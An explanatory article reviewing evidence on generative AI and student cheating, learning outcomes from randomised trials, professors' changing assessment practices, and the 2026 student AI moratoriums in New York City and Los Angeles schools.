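The first good evidence came from high schools. Denise Pope and Victor Lee, education researchers at Stanford, drew on anonymous surveys that Pope's nonprofit, Challenge Success, had run for over 15 years. The surveys ask students about specific acts in the past month, such as copying material word for word or looking at someone else's answers in a test, rather than whether they cheat. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), Pope said that 60 to 70% of students reported at least one such act before ChatGPT, and that the figure in 2023 was about the same or slightly lower.

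The Times reported these results in December 2023. In *False Alarm*, a syndicated version of the story, Singer wrote that the 2023 surveys covered more than 40 high schools and that the alarm "may have been overblown — at least in high schools". The original headline, which is preserved in Slashdot's *Cheating Fears Over Chatbots Were Overblown, New Research Suggests*, omits the limit to high schools. Singer also cited a Pew Research Center survey of more than 1,400 teenagers that autumn, in which only 13% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

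*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), which compared surveys of three high schools from before and after ChatGPT's release, also found cheating relatively stable. These studies are good evidence against a sudden wave of new cheaters in 2023. They are less informative about how much each student cheated. They count students who cheated at least once, so a student who copied one homework answer counts the same as one who had a chatbot write every essay. If students who already cheated had switched to ChatGPT and cheated more often, the total would not have changed.

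Chatbot use for schoolwork has since grown. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports that 54% of the 1,458 teenagers in a Pew survey published in February 2026 used chatbots for schoolwork, and 10% relied on them for most or all of it. The earlier question covered only ChatGPT, but that difference cannot explain most of the fourfold increase. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that the share of students from middle school to college using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025 in surveys by the research organisation RAND.

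Most of that use may be honest. The figure in Small's headline is the share of teenagers who think students at their school use AI to cheat at least somewhat often, not the share who cheat. A few notorious classmates could lead a whole year group to give that answer.

The largest university study surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. Its lead author, Igor Chirikov, told Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley that about two-thirds used generative AI and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. That is roughly 6% of all the students surveyed. The researchers asked about cheating indirectly to encourage honesty, but students could report only what they recognised as against the rules. Chirikov also said the survey already felt like it was "from a past life". Among daily users, 26% had cheated, compared with 7% of monthly users, but he did not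 know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students who cheat use AI more.

In an Inside Higher Ed poll cited by Michigan Public's *College students, professors are making their own AI rules*, about 85% of undergraduates were using AI for coursework by July 2025, and roughly 19% had used it to write full essays. In Kumar's anonymous survey of his introductory philosophy class, 68% admitted having used AI against a course's rules. One class is weak evidence about students nationally, but his figure and the poll both suggest that the 9% figure is out of date.

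None of these university surveys used the same questions before and after ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether AI added to cheating or replaced older methods. Cheating was common either way. In a 2024 Harvard Crimson survey, 47% of 850 seniors said they had cheated, according to Social Science Space (2026).

Counting flagged essays would not settle the question either. The writing teacher Anna Mills saw significantly more essays flagged in the fall of 2025, but wondered in *A brief update* whether Turnitin had changed its algorithm.

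### Rewriting the rules

Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Vermont were adding generative AI to their definitions of plagiarism when Huang wrote. A chatbot's essay fits poorly under plagiarism, because an accuser normally proves plagiarism by producing the source. Like the Dallas seminary's honor code, such a definition doesn't specify how much help a student may accept.

Many later rules left that question to individual courses. Fortune (2025) quoted a university email warning professors that without a statement on AI, students "may be more likely to use these technologies inappropriately". The same article describes a Carnegie Mellon University student, then learning English, who wrote an assignment in his own language and translated it with DeepL, an AI program. He did not realise that DeepL had also altered his wording, and a detector flagged the result. According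 to Barrie 360, Carnegie Mellon has told its faculty that a blanket ban on AI "is not a viable policy" unless faculty make other changes.

Universities also wrote procedures for accusations. Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* requires an instructor to gather evidence, notify the student and try to meet them before deciding whether a violation more likely than not occurred. The student can appeal. The University of Rochester's *Addressing AI Misuse* advises instructors to ask students to explain terms and theories in their papers before accusing them.

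In January 2026 a New York court refused to dismiss a student's lawsuit against Adelphi University, which had found him responsible for plagiarism involving AI. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court concluded that the finding was without merit because Adelphi had not considered his evidence.

Palmer (November 2026) reported in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?* that academics had reached no consensus on what separates acceptable AI help from dishonesty, even in their own work, and that many who used AI were reluctant to disclose it.

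## Changes to exams, evidence on learning and limits on AI in schools

Teachers who watch students write don't need an AI detector or an agreed definition of acceptable AI help. Huang reported in 2023 that some professors were moving to supervised exams, and almost three years later others were still making the change. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI use explodes on Minnesota college, university campuses* (2025), Cat Saint-Croix, who teaches philosophy at the University of Minnesota, said her students had always done logic problems by hand in class and now took nearly all their exams on paper. Keenan Hartert gives all his biology tests on paper and in person at Minnesota State University, Mankato. Moumita Dasgupta, who chairs the physics department at Augsburg University, is a fan of AI, but she gives frequent short quizzes in class, counts homework for less than before and has added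 oral exams to her midterms.

Many science and maths courses at Columbia University already based grades largely on in-class exams, and professors now give homework less weight, according to Columbia Magazine's *Chatbots Have Entered the Classroom. What Happens Next?* (2026). The university's teaching centre has suggested setting fewer take-home tests and requiring several drafts of an essay. Professors still ban AI on most graded assignments.

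These accounts come from a few professors and a university's own magazine. They show that supervised exams returned in some courses, including science courses, but not what share of grades now comes from supervised work at these universities or the three Huang named.

Saint-Croix expects that courses with a lot of writing may add long in-class writing sessions, similar to science labs, and that teachers will then cover less material. If a course with 40 hours of class time used five two-hour sessions for writing, it would lose a quarter of its teaching time.

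Students also lose practice in revision, as Aumann and the high school senior Elizabeth Gallori warned in 2023. Nicole Wallack, who directs Columbia's Undergraduate Writing Program, told Columbia Magazine that writing teaches students to tolerate uncertainty and "not being done yet". Students in her program write multiple drafts and discuss their ideas one-on-one with instructors, and a timed exam leaves little room for either.

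Dal Liddle, who teaches English at Augsburg, combines the two approaches. He gives some paper tests in class and collects handwritten samples to learn how each student writes. He also sometimes has students write in Google Docs, which lets them revise and records their changes. But that record is weak evidence of who did the thinking, because a student can slowly retype a chatbot's essay from another screen.

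### Questions that a chatbot cannot answer

Some of the professors Huang interviewed hoped to keep the take-home essay by asking about obscure texts, recent events or students' own lives. The first two approaches relied on gaps in what ChatGPT had learned. Current chatbots can search the web and read uploaded documents, so they can now discuss obscure texts. In a Columbia history seminar, students used chatbots to look for hidden connections in thousands of government documents, which are far more obscure than Shakespeare's early sonnets. Their professor, Matthew Connelly, said the programs still made "outrageous errors", so a student who submits such work unchecked may get a poor grade, but this is a much smaller obstacle than the one Aldama had in mind.

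Hartert has his genetics students trace traits through their own families, and thinks that making up something so personal would take more effort than doing the assignment. That was a good argument when students had to invent the details themselves, but a chatbot can produce three generations of relatives with a plausible pattern of colour blindness in seconds, and a teacher has no easy way to check them. The assignment may still reduce cheating by giving students something they want to find out, and Hartert's final project includes a spoken part, which is harder to fake.

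A personal style is not a reliable barrier either. Students in another Columbia course had chatbots analyse their prose and rewrite a stodgy academic passage in the same style. This often took dozens of careful prompts, which would deter a student in a hurry but not a determined one.

*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a study of how vulnerable university courses are to AI, recommends that teachers assume students will use AI on unsupervised work. Kevin Roose had suggested the same in January 2023. The study also suggests returning to in-person exams for courses that mainly test memorised facts.

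### Professors who teach with AI, and those who refuse

Three years after Huang's article, the Times published *A.I. Is Coming to Class. These Professors Want to Ease Your Worries* (Otterman, 2026), about writing teachers who were building their own chatbots. The first-year writing program at Barnard College in Manhattan generally bans generative AI, but its director, Wendy Schor-Haim, made an exception for Benjamin Breyer. He and a programmer had spent thousands of hours on a chatbot called Althea, which gives students practice in skills such as annotating texts and forming a thesis but will not write anything for them.

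Breyer tested Althea for three semesters by comparing a section that used it with an otherwise identical section that barred AI. After the first year, the students without AI had done better on his writing exercises. Over the summer he made the chatbot less disruptive and its questions more focused, and in the fall the students with Althea did better for the first time. This is more evidence than most teachers collect about their own methods, and Breyer deserves credit for reporting the poor first-year results. But he designed the chatbot and assessed the results himself, and with so few students, the Althea section may simply have had stronger students that fall.

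Alexa Alice Joubin made a similar chatbot at George Washington University, one of the three universities that Huang listed as phasing out take-home work. The chatbot helps students refine research questions and summarises readings. Joubin argues that students already use ChatGPT, so they are better off with a program that asks them reflective questions and protects their privacy. However, she noticed that students tended to rush to it for summaries just before class, which suggested they had not done the reading.

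Schor-Haim, who has never tried ChatGPT, runs classes without screens and shows students how she marks up printed texts with coloured highlighters. She told Otterman that students tend to use AI "to do the work that we are here to teach them how to do", and that it does the work very badly. Her program's policy also says that AI is often wrong and perpetuates misogyny and racial bias. The complaint about quality gets weaker as chatbots improve, but students then have more reason to hand over the work, which strengthens her point that they miss the practice they need. Liddle, who forbids AI in his courses, similarly thinks it keeps students from gaining job skills, critical thinking and knowledge.

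Connelly encourages students to use AI for research but strongly discourages them from using it to write, because in history, he says, "writing is thinking".

Most universities leave these choices to individual professors, and Glover told Huang that Florida did too. Administrators also often give students access to AI tools through the university's own systems, Otterman reported, so a professor may forbid a chatbot that the university provides. Columbia lets students use AI in coursework only when a professor explicitly allows it. That rule would have given Lizzie Shackney, the Penn student in Huang's article, an answer. But students at a Columbia symposium in 2026 still asked whether a ban covered discussing the weaknesses of a finished draft with a chatbot, and whether their grades would suffer if they obeyed while classmates did not.

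### What students learned in controlled trials

Since Huang's article appeared, researchers have run many randomised trials, which decide by chance which students get AI. This makes the groups similar on average at the start, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the AI. The most useful trials test students afterwards without AI, because a chatbot can improve an assignment without teaching the student anything.

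In one of the best-known trials, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 high school students in Turkey practise maths in four 90-minute sessions. Students who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot got better practice grades but did 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Another group used a version that withheld answers and gave hints based on teachers' guidance, which reduced the harm.

Barcaui (2025) had 85 business students in Brazil prepare a presentation, with either ChatGPT or traditional materials. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have learned less simply because they studied for a little over half as long. That would still be a harm of using ChatGPT, but a teacher could reduce it by requiring more work.

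In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. The students with AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking for information.

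The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This fits the Turkish result well. But students were randomly assigned only to have AI or not, and they chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic and might have remembered more anyway.

The largest gain in a school trial came from Sierra Leone, where 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 took part for eight weeks. Teachers used Google's Gemini in half of the maths lessons, with students working in pairs towards goals the teacher had set. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Students who were already good at maths gained more. Google helped run this study of its own product. The lessons also included pair work and class discussion, so Gemini may not account for the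 whole gain.

A larger trial in the United States was less encouraging. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a maths practice program for some of 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8. The tutor slowed these students down, and they answered fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test.

The study closest to Huang's subject was observational. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online maths program, from before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After the release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems. When they later answered questions under supervision, their odds of getting the text problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. For a student who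 used to get 80% of them right, that would mean a fall to 75%. The researchers could not see who used a chatbot, but few other causes would affect only one kind of problem. Unsupervised homework may therefore have become less useful as practice, even when it does not count towards a grade.

### The Stanford review

All these trials appear in AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review published at Stanford on November 10. Walker, Fesler and colleagues identified 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of 1,686. The share is low partly because many of the papers only describe how people use AI or review other work. But of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 set out to test an effect, and only 32 met the standard.

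Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. Only five of the new studies of student use took place in American schools, and the earlier review included none. No study yet shows whether gains last beyond the short term. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reported for Education Week that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all came with caveats.

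Less selective reviews report more positive results. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of studies that pool the results of many others to estimate the effect of AI in education. All 39 were positive, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Pooling cannot correct the errors in weak studies, because if most of them err in the same direction, the average does too.

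Students' impressions are also a poor guide to what helps them learn. In a trial with 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only used a chatbot. Still, the students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

*Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that in two randomised trials of AI tutoring, 40% to 47% of students never opened the program, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. The article also reports that the strongest results came from AI that supported human tutors. In one such trial, with 900 tutors and 1,800 students, a program suggested what tutors should say next. Their students mastered more of the lesson topics, and the students of the weakest tutors benefited most.

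### How New York and Los Angeles returned to restrictions

School districts had to decide what to do long before most of this evidence existed. New York City's schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block on ChatGPT in May 2023. Klein (2023), in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*, quotes him as saying that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. Banks had seen teachers at a Queens middle school have students check ChatGPT's accuracy and debate its ethics. Other districts also changed course, including Walla Walla, Washington, which blocked ChatGPT in February 2023 and unblocked it in July, according to Singer (2023), in *How Teachers and Students Think about and Use A.I.*

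New York did not issue detailed guidance until March 24, 2026. New York City Public Schools (2026) used a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk, recommending it for tasks such as brainstorming and scheduling and prohibiting it for grading, counselling and monitoring behaviour. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that almost all student use fell under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents objected fiercely, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

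On September 2, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by students in the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the system, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school students may use five approved programs under a teacher's supervision, and all high school students will take two 45-minute lessons a year on AI and its risks. The city makes exceptions for career courses, students with disabilities and students learning English. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

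Los Angeles announced a broader moratorium the same day, covering all of its roughly 378,000 students. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after a lesson in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reported that software now blocks generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets, and that the decision surprised even the school board. The district says the limits will remain while it reviews how students use AI and what safeguards they need. A committee will make recommendations by the end of the school year.

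Los Angeles had earlier launched its own school chatbot, Ed, with great fanfare, but the startup that built it could not serve such a large district, Natasha Singer of the Times recalled in PBS's *Schools Race to Keep Pace with AI in the Classroom* (2026). Miami-Dade, the third-largest district, spent months testing several chatbots, including by saying awful things to them, then chose Gemini for more than 100,000 high school students and trained over 1,000 teachers.

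### The reasons in 2023 and in 2026

Los Angeles cited academic honesty when it blocked ChatGPT in 2022, but cheating was a much less prominent reason for limiting AI in 2026. In the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Samuels argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems and getting them wrong, and that no chatbot can do this for them. Mamdani also cited children's privacy and AI companies' profit motives. He distinguished between younger and older children, comparing AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a sixteen-year-old can learn to handle.

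New York's main reason changed less than this suggests. Jenna Lyle, the city's spokeswoman, had already said in January 2023 that ChatGPT did not build critical thinking. But the new policy also covers AI inside other software, with the city switching off AI features in more than 38 products or dropping the products, and organised parents now demand such limits. Singer told PBS that parents were wary partly because laptops and coding lessons had not transformed education as technology companies promised. The American Federation of Teachers, which had accepted about $23 million from AI companies for teacher training in 2025, changed its position too. Its president, Randi Weingarten, now wants elementary schools to keep students away from AI.

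Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, except for research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. The Sierra Leone trial fits that exception, and the American trial of an AI maths tutor supports him. But Walker and colleagues also include two studies of about 4,800 American sixth graders, in which students who used an AI reading and writing program called Coursemojo scored higher on state tests. Students were not randomly assigned to the program, so those who used it may have differed in other ways. The studies contradict the mayor only if no company sponsored them. Either way, there is little evidence for these ages, which supports testing AI in a few schools more than giving it to everyone.

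### Objections to the new limits

Victor Lee, the Stanford researcher who had helped survey cheating in high schools, doubts that a district can switch off generative AI. He told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that it is "hard to disentangle" from other software, since it now appears in search engines, translation apps and presentation tools. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but they can hardly avoid reading them. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group urging caution about AI, called this kind of objection "a lazy argument". She has a point, because a district can block chatbots that write essays even if it cannot remove every automatic summary.

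Others worry about losing useful tools. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English. New York's exceptions address much of this concern. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who favours restrictions, would rather schools or communities set them, because families in a large district want different things. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, supported the city's caution but asked that high school students get more than an hour a week with AI career tools.

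New York's AI Moratorium Coalition wants stricter rules. It objects to the high school pilots and to how few limits there are on staff. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher who also wants more restrictions, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers are especially vulnerable because people use chatbots as free therapy.

The oldest objection to limiting AI in schools is that students can use chatbots at home. Brookings' *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom* also raised it. When a reporter put this to Samuels, he said the city would keep helping teachers deal with it.

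New York also plans to spend the year assessing the moratorium's effects, and a group of students, parents, educators and experts will report on them. The effects will be hard to measure because the moratorium covers nearly every student in the affected grades, leaving no similar group in the city for comparison. The high school pilots could provide better evidence if the city chose the participating classes by lottery and then tested all the students without AI.
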